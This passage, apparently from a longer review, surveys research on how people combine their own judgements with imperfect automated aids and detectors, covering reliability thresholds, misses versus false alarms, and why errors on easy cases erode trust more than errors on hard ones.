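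The table applies the seven models to a person who is right 80% of the time and an aid that is right 93% of the time, assuming that neither is biased towards one answer. Working alone, the person has a *d′* of 1.68 and the aid has one of 2.95.

| Model | How the two judgements become one | Predicted *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the strength of evidence from both, giving more weight to the more sensitive observer | 3.40 |
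| Uniform weighting | Average the evidence with equal weights | 3.28 |
| Contingent criterion | Set the best criterion after each report by the aid | 3.09 |
| Best decides | Always use the answer of the more sensitive observer | 2.95 |
| No/no | Answer "absent" only if both do | 2.85 |
| Probability matching | After a disagreement, follow the aid with a probability equal to its reliability | 2.82 |
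| Coin flip | After a disagreement, choose at random | 2.21 |

The first two models need an aid that reports how strong its evidence is, while the others need only a yes or no. Optimal weighting gives the highest predicted sensitivity, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared *d′* values. A second observer with any sensitivity should therefore help, provided that the two observers' errors are independent. The order of the lower rows depends on how good the person is at the task.

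In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people judged whether blue or orange was the more common colour in images of random dots. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. The first experiment tested 40 adults, who worked both alone and with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid gave only its answer in one of the three experiments, and also showed how strong its evidence was in the other two.

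People's sensitivity with the aid was far below the statistical ideal and closest to the predictions of the two least efficient models. Showing the strength of the aid's evidence made little difference. If the person in the table chose by coin flip, they would be right about 86.5% of the time. The aid is right 93% of the time, so someone who used it this way would do better by copying it.

The images in the dot task all fell within the same narrow range of difficulty, so there were no conspicuously easy ones for the aid to make errors on. Users still underused it, so errors on easy targets may add to disuse but can't explain all of it.

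People also do worse than their aid when they compare photographs of faces. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), Carragher, Sturman and Hancock asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. They first reanalysed data from 101 people whose aid, a simulated face recognition system, was right on 82 of 84 pairs. Average accuracy rose from 76% without the aid to 85% with it. Copying the aid's answers would have given 97.6%, so people gained less than half of the possible improvement.

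Participants who would choose help from the computer over help from another person next time had improved by about 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for those who preferred a person. They stated this preference only after the task, so it may have been a result of how much the aid had helped them as much as a cause. Carragher and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered experiment with 160 people, using an aid that was 95% accurate, and also measured trust before the task. People who trusted automation more, relative to their confidence in themselves, gained more from the aid, but on average even those who said they trusted it were less accurate than the aid alone.

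A few participants scored 100% with the aid's help by accepting all its correct decisions and catching all its errors. This shows that people can outperform a good aid, at least when they can see some of its errors. Carragher and colleagues also cite Madhavan and colleagues for the idea that obvious errors may make people distrust a system's other decisions, but their own experiment did not compare aids that made obvious errors with aids that made subtle ones.

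Task difficulty and an aid's reliability may also affect how efficiently people process its advice. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students classify shapes as closer to a circle or to an ellipse. Two of the four shapes were clear examples, and the other two lay near the boundary. Each student completed one session without an aid, one with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and one with an aid that was right 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compared response times with and without an aid to see whether the advice made decisions more or less efficient.

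Correct advice generally left efficiency unchanged, though the aid's benefits were clearer on the difficult shapes. People took longer to reach a correct answer with the 50% aid than with no aid, so even advice that carries no information can take time to dismiss. Wrong advice slowed them further. When Zhang and colleagues randomly mixed aids of different reliability in a second experiment, each aid's reliability mattered less, and whether each piece of advice was correct mattered more.

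Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes, which they took as a sign of inattention. A student who sensibly followed the 82% accurate aid whenever a shape was unclear would also be expected to make these errors, so the results may slightly understate how much people rely on a good aid in hard cases.

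### The disputed 70% threshold

In a widely cited review of experiments, Wickens and Dixon concluded that aids less than roughly 70% reliable tend to leave people worse off than having no aid. Zhang and colleagues give the critical range as 70 to 75%. An imagery unit could easily treat such a threshold as an acceptance test for a detector.

The models in the table above do not imply such a threshold. A person who combines the evidence well gains something from any aid that does better than chance, and ignoring a useless aid does no harm. If unreliable aids do harm, the harm must come from how people respond to them, for instance by being drawn into wrong answers or distracted. The threshold then depends on the task and the kind of error as well as on the aid.

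Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found a large difference between two aids that were both 60% reliable. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range 40 times in 80 trials. One aid raised the alarm all 40 times but also raised 32 false alarms. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40.

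Students who monitored the gauge without an aid had a *d′* of 3.03, compared with 2.61 for those whose aid missed failures and 2.04 for those whose aid raised false alarms. Only the false alarm group did significantly worse than the unaided group, though with about eight students in each group, a smaller harm could easily have gone undetected. Students accepted 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the misses. Dixon and colleagues had told them which kind of error to expect, so those with the miss-prone aid knew that the absence of an alarm meant little and watched the gauge themselves.

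Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, tested the 70% threshold directly in a search for military vehicles. He argued that the threshold was an average over very different studies and might not apply to any particular one. He found that the reliability an aid needed depended on whether it produced misses or false alarms, how far away the vehicles were, and whether people had to find a vehicle or identify its type. It also varied too much between measures of performance to give a single figure.

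*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) describes such an experiment with 140 students and online workers. Participants searched simulated grassland for tanks and clicked on each one they found, with no time limit. A tank icon hovered over each place where the aid reported a tank. The aid missed some tanks for one group and marked some houses as tanks for the other. Its reliability ranged from 25% to 100%.

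The aid that missed tanks never made people miss more of them than they did without help, even when it marked only a quarter of the tanks. People searched for longer and found the unmarked ones themselves. With the aid that wrongly marked houses, even a modest number of errors made people miss more tanks than they did unaided, especially distant ones. As its errors increased, people spent less time searching. Both groups reported similar levels of trust, so their ratings would not have shown which aid was making people miss more tanks.

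Part of that difference may come from the experiment's design. Monfort and colleagues included 36 marked or unmarked objects in each set of scenes. In the set with the worst version of the false-alarm aid, 27 were houses and only 9 were tanks, while the matching set for the other group contained 36 tanks. People may search less carefully when targets are rare, so having fewer tanks could have added to the effect of the false icons.

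These results contradict Madhavan and colleagues less than they first seem to. Nothing blocked the view of the tanks and people had unlimited time to search, so a person who distrusted the aid could compensate by searching harder. On a difficult trial where more searching would not reveal the target, a person who distrusts the aid can only guess.

Findings from other studies differ on which errors are worse. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis from Georgia Tech, found that false alarms lowered trust significantly more than misses did, whereas Madhavan and colleagues found that the two had similar effects. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, concluded that misses were more harmful. In their experiment, people did better on both tasks with an alerting system that produced four false alarms for every miss. A plausible reason for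 the different findings is that some false alarms take longer to check than others. A person can quickly dismiss a false alarm if a glance shows that nothing is there, but a marked house on the horizon takes longer to rule out.

An overall threshold also hides how a detector's accuracy differs between easy and hard images. Suppose the analyst's detector were right on only 50% of easy images but 85% of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall reliability would be 67.5%, so a unit that applied the 70% rule would reject it. If she could tell the two kinds of image apart, she would still reach 92% by using her own judgement on the easy images and the detector on the hard ones. But she would see it fail on half the easy images, and on Madhavan and colleagues' evidence she would probably stop relying on it for the hard ones too.

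## How people notice an aid's mistakes

Like the students at Fort Sill, a working analyst seldom learns the right answer for each photograph, so she notices a detector's errors mainly on images she finds easy. People may lose more trust over errors on easy images simply because those are most of the errors they know about.

### Judging an aid by one's own answers

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people who get no feedback use their own confidence instead. Someone who is certain of her answer can be equally certain that an adviser who disagrees is wrong, so she trusts that adviser less. If she was partly guessing, the disagreement gives her less reason to distrust the adviser.

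In one experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes contained more dots after seeing them for 160 milliseconds. They rated their confidence, heard a recorded adviser's opinion, and could then revise their answer. Half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback. Both groups valued the more accurate advisers, so people can learn something about an adviser without learning the right answers. But the advisers had human faces and voices, and people may judge a machine differently.

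Simply counting agreements would be a poor method. If a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two possible answers they agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Pescetelli and Yeung adjusted the dots so that each volunteer would be right about 71% of the time. A volunteer with that accuracy agrees with a perfect adviser on 71% of trials, and with an adviser who is right 90% of the time on 67%. If she blames the adviser for every disagreement, she will conclude that a perfect adviser is right only 71% of the time. Her estimate improves if she gives less weight to disagreements where she was unsure, but this doesn't help when she and the adviser make the same mistakes. She will then overrate the adviser, just as an analyst would overrate a detector that misses the same hidden vehicles she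 does.

### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

Papenmeier and colleagues measured how far people's impressions of an aid's accuracy can differ from its real accuracy. Their 225 online participants each read 30 sentences from descriptions of jackets and laptops, each labelled "jacket" or "laptop", and said whether the label was correct. They received no feedback and did not know whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels.

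Each participant saw the labels from one of five invented classifiers. Three of the classifiers labelled the same ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible sentences. Each made eight errors, all on sentences of one kind, so all three were 73% accurate. Afterwards, participants estimated how many labels had been correct and rated the classifier's performance from 1 to 7.

| Where the eight errors fell | Estimated accuracy | Agreement with the labels on those ten sentences | Average rating |
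|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 21% | 5.29 |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 58% | 5.49 |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 67% | 5.87 |

Someone who knew all the answers would have agreed with two of the ten labels. People came very close to this on the easy sentences, but on the difficult ones they accepted more than half of the labels, although eight in ten were wrong.

Participants' own uncertainty explains only part of this. Judges who saw no labels got about three quarters of the difficult sentences right. At that rate, participants would have agreed with about 35% of the labels, but they accepted 58%. Several participants said they had sided with the label when in doubt, and one "answered affirmatively unless it was obvious" that the label could not apply. Errors on hard cases are therefore difficult to notice because people often don't know the right answer and because wrong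 advice can persuade them.

The differences in estimated accuracy were all statistically significant. On average, participants rejected about 11 of the 30 labels when the errors were easy, 6 when they were difficult and 4 when they were impossible. Their accuracy estimates imply about 10, 8 and 7 errors. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes come to mind more readily when people form an opinion of a classifier, which would give those mistakes extra weight. This explanation isn't needed to account for the figures, because extra weight for easy errors should have made the estimates differ more than the numbers of rejected labels did, and they differed less.

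The ratings are weaker evidence. Participants rated the classifier with impossible errors significantly higher than the other two, but their ratings of the classifiers with easy and difficult errors did not differ significantly. The experiment also used text and did not test whether people would later rely less on the classifier that seemed worse.

The other two classifiers made no errors. Participants judged one 95% accurate on a set of 30 easy sentences and the other 82% accurate on the mixed set. They had rejected about three of the second classifier's labels but estimated that five or six were wrong, perhaps because they remembered accepting some labels with misgivings. People can therefore underestimate an aid's accuracy on hard cases even when it is right. For example, when a detector correctly marks a vehicle that an analyst can't make out, she may count the detection as a false alarm.

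### Two detectors with 50 errors each

Suppose two detectors each make 50 errors in 1,000 images, so both are 95% reliable. Detector A makes 10 errors on easy targets and 40 on hard ones, while Detector B makes 40 on easy targets and 10 on hard ones. An analyst notices every error on an easy target but only 30% of those on hard targets.

| | Errors noticed | Apparent accuracy | Errors unnoticed |
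|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10 + 12 = 22 | 97.8% | 28 |
| Detector B | 40 + 3 = 43 | 95.7% | 7 |

Detector B appears to make nearly twice as many mistakes as Detector A, so the analyst would think less of it. But Detector B serves her better, because if she corrects the mistakes she notices and leaves the correct answers alone, only 7 of its errors will reach her final report, compared with 28 of Detector A's.

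Both detectors look better than they are because the example ignores correct answers that she takes for errors. If she mistook 20 of each detector's correct answers for errors, they would appear 95.8% and 93.7% accurate, and the gap between them would stay the same.

The gap shrinks as she notices more of the hard errors, for instance by checking a random sample of images against the right answers. If she notices every easy error and a share *q* of the hard ones, she sees 10 + 40*q* errors from Detector A and 40 + 10*q* from Detector B, a difference of 30(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.3, the difference is 21 errors.

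### Misses and false alarms

People can also overlook an error because of where they look. A detector that raises a false alarm marks the place the analyst needs to check. When it misses a target, it marks nothing, so she has to search the whole photograph to discover the mistake.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments on this question from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Participants searched cloudy grey images for a T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. A simulated model drew a blue box around any shape it classified as a target. Participants knew the model could be wrong but received no feedback on their answers.

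In the second experiment, the model made equal numbers of false alarms, misses and combined errors. In a combined error, it boxed the wrong shape while a real target was elsewhere. The table shows how often participants still answered correctly when the model made a false alarm or a miss.

| Model's reliability | Correct despite a false alarm | Correct despite a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% |
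| 80% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% |

In the first experiment, people who worked without the model found about 74% of the targets. People who worked with it found a smaller share of the targets it missed, so the absence of a box seems to have discouraged them from searching. In the third experiment, participants whose model made no errors other than misses still caught fewer than half of those misses. They had gone through less screening than the people in the second experiment, and they did worse on the model's errors generally.

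People also overlooked more errors when errors were rare. In the second experiment, they were significantly worse at rejecting false alarms from a model that was right 95% of the time than from one that was right 50% of the time, even though they only had to look inside the box to check. In the third experiment, people who accepted false alarms answered faster than people who rejected them, which suggests that the faster group hadn't checked. A good detector may thus keep people's trust partly because people stop checking for its mistakes.

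Matzen and colleagues found a related pattern among people whose model was right half the time. Those who overestimated its accuracy were correct on 67% of the items it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. The first group may have overrated the model because they noticed fewer errors, or searched less because they thought well of it. Across all levels of reliability, though, 98 people underestimated the model's accuracy and 42 overestimated it. Overlooking errors did not generally lead people to overrate the model, perhaps because they also mistook some of its correct answers for errors, as Papenmeier and colleagues' participants apparently did.

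Instructions affected how many of the aid's misses people caught. In their fourth experiment, Matzen and colleagues told some participants that images without a target mattered most, and these people searched the unmarked images for longer. With a model that was 70% reliable, they found 51% of the targets it missed, compared with 28% for people told that all images mattered equally. The participants had little reason to try hard, but an analyst who fears missing a real vehicle might search more thoroughly without any prompting.

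Experiments have produced mixed results on whether false alarms damage trust more than misses do. False alarms might be expected to do more damage if they are easier to notice. The Georgia Tech thesis found lower trust after false alarms, but in the driving-simulator experiment in *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), users trusted an automated driving system more when its errors were false alarms. A driver can hardly overlook a miss if the car is heading for an obstacle, so which error is more noticeable may depend on the task.

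Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made misses and false alarms equally noticeable in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to one kind of error or the other. Trust fell by similar amounts with both. This fits the idea that the differences in trust found in earlier studies came from how visible the errors were, although a firmer test would also include errors of unequal visibility in the same task.

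People still used the two aids differently. They acted on warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied more on the absence of a warning when it was prone to false alarms. Both habits are sensible, because in each case people relied more on the kind of report that the aid seldom got wrong. People who notice an error evidently also consider which kind of report was wrong.

Errors may be easier to notice in experiments than in real use. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), a NASA-supported presentation on automated air traffic, describes the error rates of about 30% in previous experiments as unrealistically high. An analyst whose detector errs once in 100 images has few errors to notice, and she may overlook a larger share of them, based on Matzen and colleagues' evidence.

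### Unannounced drops in reliability

A detector can become less reliable without warning, for instance when snow changes how the ground looks. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how large a drop in reliability must be before people report it. In the experiment they analysed, 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially right 75% or 90% of the time. After at least 60 practice trials, the aid's reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Over the next 100 trials, participants checked the aid's individual answers and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had become less reliable.

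They needed many trials to decide. According to Tan and colleagues' fitted curves, the chance that a typical participant had reported even a 10-point drop within 20 trials was only about 14%. The same curves give these chances of a report within 100 trials:

| Initial reliability | No drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues define the detection threshold as the drop in an aid's accuracy that people have a 50% chance of reporting. After 100 trials, the threshold was 2.5 percentage points for the aid that began at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that began at 90%. People needed a larger drop before they reported a decline in the better aid, which suggests that they attributed its first extra errors to bad luck.

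People were more willing to report a failure in the 75% aid (in signal detection terms, they had a lower criterion), so their lower threshold for it does not mean that they judged it more accurately. Nearly a third would have reported a failure when nothing had changed. With the 90% aid, the chance of a report rose more steeply as the drop in accuracy grew, so people were better at telling real drops from ordinary runs of errors. This may be because a 5-point drop raises the number of errors by half when an aid starts at 90%, but only by a fifth when it starts at 75%.

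Drops on hard images would be especially difficult to notice. If the analyst sees only 30% of hard errors, a 10-point drop caused entirely by them will look to her like a 3-point drop. The same number of new errors on easy images would look like the full 10 points. She could therefore lose confidence in a detector that has begun to miss tanks in open fields long before she suspects one that has become equally unreliable in woodland.

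### When people learn about every error

If errors on easy targets damage trust more than errors on hard targets only because people notice more of them, the difference should shrink as people learn about the errors on hard targets too. In the example of the two detectors, *q* would rise to 1 and both would appear 95% accurate. Any remaining difference would have to come from what people infer from an error once they know the outcome.

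Lu and Yin (2021) ran the closest test, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. They answered first, then saw a model's prediction, then gave a final answer. The first 20 were cases on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly agreed. The model matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. Lu and Yin then measured how willing participants were to follow the model on ten further cases.

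Without feedback, how often people and the model agreed on the confident cases significantly affected how much people relied on the model later. In a second experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before they continued. As the noticing explanation predicts, their reliance then depended mostly on that figure, and the earlier agreement no longer mattered.

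The test is still indirect. Participants learned one overall figure, not which predictions had been wrong, so they may have dropped their own impressions in favour of the official figure. Lu and Yin also deliberately included cases on which most people were confident but wrong, so some of the model's predictions that looked like errors on easy cases were correct.

In a third experiment, confident disagreements with the model reduced people's reliance on it when they had agreed with it mostly on cases they felt sure about, but made no difference when they had agreed mostly on cases they were unsure about. If people simply counted the errors they noticed, confident disagreements would have reduced their reliance either way.

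In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) instead varied how often an algorithm agreed with people on hard cases. Their 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, and the algorithm matched their first answers on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. Only some participants learned the true outcome after each case. The amount of agreement had little effect on how much participants later relied on the algorithm. More agreement made them more confident in their predictions, but only when they received no feedback.

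The weak effect on reliance makes sense if people who are unsure of their own answer don't treat a disagreement as an error. But Fogliato and colleagues did not vary errors on easy cases, so their feedback condition cannot show whether those errors reduce trust more than hard ones when people know about both. A direct test would give people either Detector A or Detector B and tell half of each group the right answer after every image. If the people who were told the answers still trusted Detector B less, noticing errors could not be the whole explanation.

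## What people infer from an error on an easy case

An analyst who learned about every error might still think worse of a detector for missing a tank in an open field than for missing a vehicle under trees. Almost nobody would have missed the tank, so she may conclude that the detector is bad at finding vehicles in general. The other error reveals little about the detector, because most people would have missed the vehicle under trees too.

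The inference can be perfectly reasonable. It depends on whether the images that are easy for people are also easy for the machine.

### Ability and difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux model this reasoning mathematically. An observer watches a person or machine attempt some tasks and tries to predict how well they will do on others. The observer assumes that each performer has a single level of ability, *θ*, and each task a single level of difficulty, *δ*. The chance of success, *p*(*θ*, *δ*), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Examiners make the same assumptions when they estimate pupils' proficiency from test scores.

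A further assumption, the monotone likelihood ratio property, concerns how much each result reveals about ability. Take a better performer with ability *θ*′ and a worse one with ability *θ*, and a harder task *δ*′ and an easier one *δ*. The condition has two parts:

*p*(*θ*′, *δ*′) / *p*(*θ*, *δ*′) ≥ *p*(*θ*′, *δ*) / *p*(*θ*, *δ*)

[1 − *p*(*θ*′, *δ*′)] / [1 − *p*(*θ*, *δ*′)] ≥ [1 − *p*(*θ*′, *δ*)] / [1 − *p*(*θ*, *δ*)]

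The first line compares success rates. Both performers usually succeed on the easy task, so a success on the hard task is stronger evidence of high ability. The second line compares failure rates. Both performers often fail on the hard task, but the better one fails far less often than the worse one on the easy task, so a failure there is stronger evidence of low ability.

The February 2025 version of the paper has the second inequality reversed. This is probably a mistake, because it would make hard failures more damaging than easy ones and contradict the prediction that Dreyfuss and Raux draw from the condition. The logistic models common in educational testing satisfy the condition as written here. Dreyfuss and Raux apply it to tasks like those in school tests, and think it would reverse for tasks so hard that even very able performers fail.

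Human projection enters the model through how difficult the person thinks a task is for the machine:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × machine difficulty

Here *λ* is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose people overlook 2 in 100 tanks in open fields, but a detector trained on other viewing angles misses 40 in 100. With a *λ* of 0.75, an analyst expects the detector to miss only 11.5 in 100, and so takes a miss as much stronger evidence of a poor detector than it is.

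Dreyfuss and Raux derive *λ* from what the person knows. She starts with human difficulty as her best guess of machine difficulty, then receives imprecise information about the machine. If *σ*<sub>s</sub> is the typical error in that information and *σ*<sub>H</sub> is how far she thinks machine difficulty might differ from human difficulty, then *λ* = *σ*<sub>s</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>s</sub>² + *σ*<sub>H</sub>²). When *σ*<sub>s</sub> is three times *σ*<sub>H</sub>, *λ* is 0.9.

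Projection is thus a sensible guess for someone who knows little about the machine, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it a bias. Someone who judged the machine separately on each kind of task would not be misled by how hard the tasks are for people, but would need many more observations to learn how well it performs.

### When strong distrust is rational

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that her new detector is good rather than poor. The table gives invented failure rates for good and poor detectors, and how sure she should be that hers is good after seeing it fail once.

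| Image on which the detector fails | Good detectors fail on | Poor detectors fail on | Belief that the detector is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, if errors follow human difficulty | 1% | 20% | 31% |
| Hard, if errors follow human difficulty | 20% | 40% | 82% |
| Either, if errors are unrelated to human difficulty | 10% | 30% | 75% |

The first figure comes from counting failures among 1,000 hypothetical detectors, 900 good and 100 poor, that each examine one easy image. Nine of the good ones fail and 20 of the poor ones do, so only 9 of the 29 failures, or 31%, come from good detectors. On a hard image, 180 good detectors and 40 poor ones fail, so 82% of the failures come from good detectors. It would take five failures on hard images to lower the analyst's belief that the detector is good at least as far as one failure on an easy image does.

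If real detectors behave as the first two rows describe, her strong distrust after an easy failure is rational. If they behave as the last row describes, she should be 75% sure after either an easy or a hard failure. An analyst who assumes the first two rows when the last one is true will distrust the detector too much after an easy failure and too little after a hard one.

Whether she should stop using the detector is a separate question. Suppose she is right on 65% of hard images by herself. The next table shows how often she should expect the detector to be right on hard images after it has failed on easy ones.

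| Easy failures seen | Expected accuracy on hard images, if errors follow human difficulty | Expected accuracy on hard images, if errors are unrelated to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 88% |
| 1 | 66% | 85% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% |

After the detector gets one easy image wrong, it is still worth following on hard images, but only barely. After two such errors, she would do better alone if the detector tends to fail on the images people find hard. If it doesn't, its expected accuracy on hard images is still 80%, and she would get about 15 fewer right in every 100 by ignoring it.

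The inference also depends on assuming that the detector has a single ability. If it misses tanks only when the camera looks straight down, a miss is strong evidence about its performance at that angle but almost no evidence about how well it detects vehicles in woodland. Neither set of failure rates would then describe the detector, and she should distrust it only for overhead photographs.

### Whether people judge machines by human difficulty

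Dreyfuss and Raux tested for projection using tasks on which it would be a mistake. They took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from TIMSS, an international school test, and measured the difficulty of each by giving it to adults online. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems. It failed on about a fifth of them at every level of difficulty, so its success was unrelated to how hard people found them.

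In December 2023, 911 participants predicted how likely ChatGPT was to solve particular problems, and 222 others made the same predictions for a randomly chosen person. Predictions for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, while predictions for a person fell from 85% to 30%. On average, participants expected ChatGPT to be right 80% of the time, which was almost exactly correct, but they wrongly expected it to have trouble with the same problems as people.

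Higher expectations of ChatGPT may account for much of the difference between its gentler slope and the slope for other people. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people gave predictions about them with nearly the same slope as those for ChatGPT. The gentler slope therefore may not mean that people project only in part.

Participants then saw ChatGPT's result on one further problem, from either the easiest or the hardest tenth, and revised their prediction for a different, hard problem. In every case they learned whether ChatGPT's answer was right, so nobody could overlook an error on a hard problem. Those who saw ChatGPT fail lost more confidence if the problem was easy than if it was hard, by about 5 percentage points according to the regression estimates.

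This is the clearest evidence that people draw a stronger conclusion from an error on an easy case than from one on a hard case, even when they know about both. The effect is modest. In the invented example, expected accuracy on hard images is 66% after an error on an easy image and 76% after an error on a hard one.

In the experiment, successes on hard problems raised confidence more than successes on easy ones, by about 13 points. This gap was larger than the one after failures. One reason may be that the prediction participants revised was always about a hard problem. Someone who has just seen ChatGPT fail on one hard problem may expect it to fail on another because the two are alike, which would offset some of the extra loss of confidence from easy failures.

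The finding about ChatGPT 3.5's performance is out of date and does not apply to every model of the time. GPT-4 answered more than 90% of the same problems correctly. Google's Bard did worse on problems that people found harder, with its success rate falling by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in difficulty. Someone who used human difficulty to predict Bard's performance would therefore have been partly right.

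People also don't generalise from every error. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and let them revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, in subjects as different as law and mathematics, so a wrong answer to one often seemed irrelevant to the other.

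Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in mathematics as closely related to ability in physics but not in literature. Photographs of vehicles in fields and in woodland probably seem more alike than any two of these subjects. This similarity would help explain why participants in Madhavan and colleagues' experiments agreed with the aid less on difficult trials if it had missed easy targets.

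### From lower expectations to less use

Projection can lead people to use a machine too much as well as too little. Dreyfuss and Raux worked out that someone who projects completely and keeps learning from results never settles on using the machine only for the tasks it does best. If she sees it outperform people on hard problems, she concludes that it has more ability than they do and must outperform them on easy ones too. If she decides that it has less ability, she stops using it altogether and sees no new results that could change her mind.

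An experiment in August 2024 tested part of this. Participants gave each of 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI system, then saw whether their choice had solved it. Half the problems were fairly easy for people and half were hard. The AI system was right on 66% of each kind, while people were right on 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI system only for the harder problems.

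At the end, each participant chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. Using the AI system for all 20 would give 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 if people solved them all.

Half the participants were told that the AI system was "Morgan", with a human-like logo, and the other half that it was a "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux expected the black-box description to weaken projection. In the Morgan group, 34% used the system for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The share who chose the best policy was 55% in the Morgan group and 73% in the black-box group. Most people in both groups therefore used the system for one kind of problem and not the other, so they did not project completely.

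These percentages come from groups of only 59 and 58 people. In the study's preregistration, *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, Raux (2024) planned for 300 to 320 participants and predicted that the black box would reduce overuse and make the best policy more common. The first sample, with groups of 150 and 159 people, confirmed the prediction about overuse but not the one about the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that some participants had misjudged which set of problems was harder for people, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" and ran the smaller study. The evidence that people's choices improved therefore comes from a small follow-up that they designed after seeing the first results.

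Participants also seem to have learned a good deal from sixty results. Their average predictions for Morgan began at 89% on the easier problems and 79% on the harder ones, and ended at 71% and 70%. By then, the averages no longer reflected how hard the problems were for humans. But participants who thought highly of Morgan on one kind of problem still tended to think highly of it on the other, as they would if they were judging a single ability.

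Raux's main experiment did not compare people who saw the AI system make errors on easy tasks with people who saw it make errors on hard ones. It also set the success rates so that people were more likely to overuse the system than to underuse it, but underuse matters more in the case of an analyst who abandons a detector. Raux's registration outlined a second experiment, which he would run if time and budget allowed, on whether a human-like description makes people more likely to reject the system for every task.

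Dreyfuss and Raux came closer to measuring disuse in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. Of two parents who asked about car seat brands, one received advice on where in the car to install a seat, and the other received advice on baby food brands. Neither answer was useful, but the first was more like a mistake a person would make.

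The experimenters recruited 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to have one. Each read five real conversations with a chatbot, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. The useless answers were more reasonable errors for 451 people and less reasonable ones for 454. Trust fell by 75% more after the less reasonable errors. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the more reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable ones.

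Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot, or about 15 people and 6 people. Because these numbers are small, the result for choice of link is more reliable.

This experiment varied how closely an error resembled one a person might make, not how difficult the questions were. For an image detector, the equivalent comparison would be between a false alarm on a vehicle-shaped bush and one on an empty lake.

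Parents may also have noticed some useless answers more easily than others. Raters judged the paired answers equally useless, but they had been told to read carefully because some answers could look useful at a glance. A parent skimming the conversations might have mistaken the advice on installing a car seat for a fair answer, but would probably not have made that mistake with the advice on baby food.

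### A test that found no significant effect on use

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues directly tested how errors on easy tasks affect people's use of AI. They preregistered the prediction that these errors would reduce use more than errors on hard tasks, and recruited 577 adults in the United States.

Participants first watched an AI tool try to produce ten diagrams from written prompts. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a branch or a similar complication. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants predicted each result before seeing it and saw a summary at the end that included the error rate.

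They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. They would write the prompts themselves and earn 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, not their bid, and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects to succeed half the time should bid about 25 cents.

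Bids fell as errors increased, from an average of $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But people who had seen errors on easy cases bid $0.23 on average and those who had seen errors on hard cases bid $0.25, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.161). The difference also did not grow when the tool made several errors instead of one.

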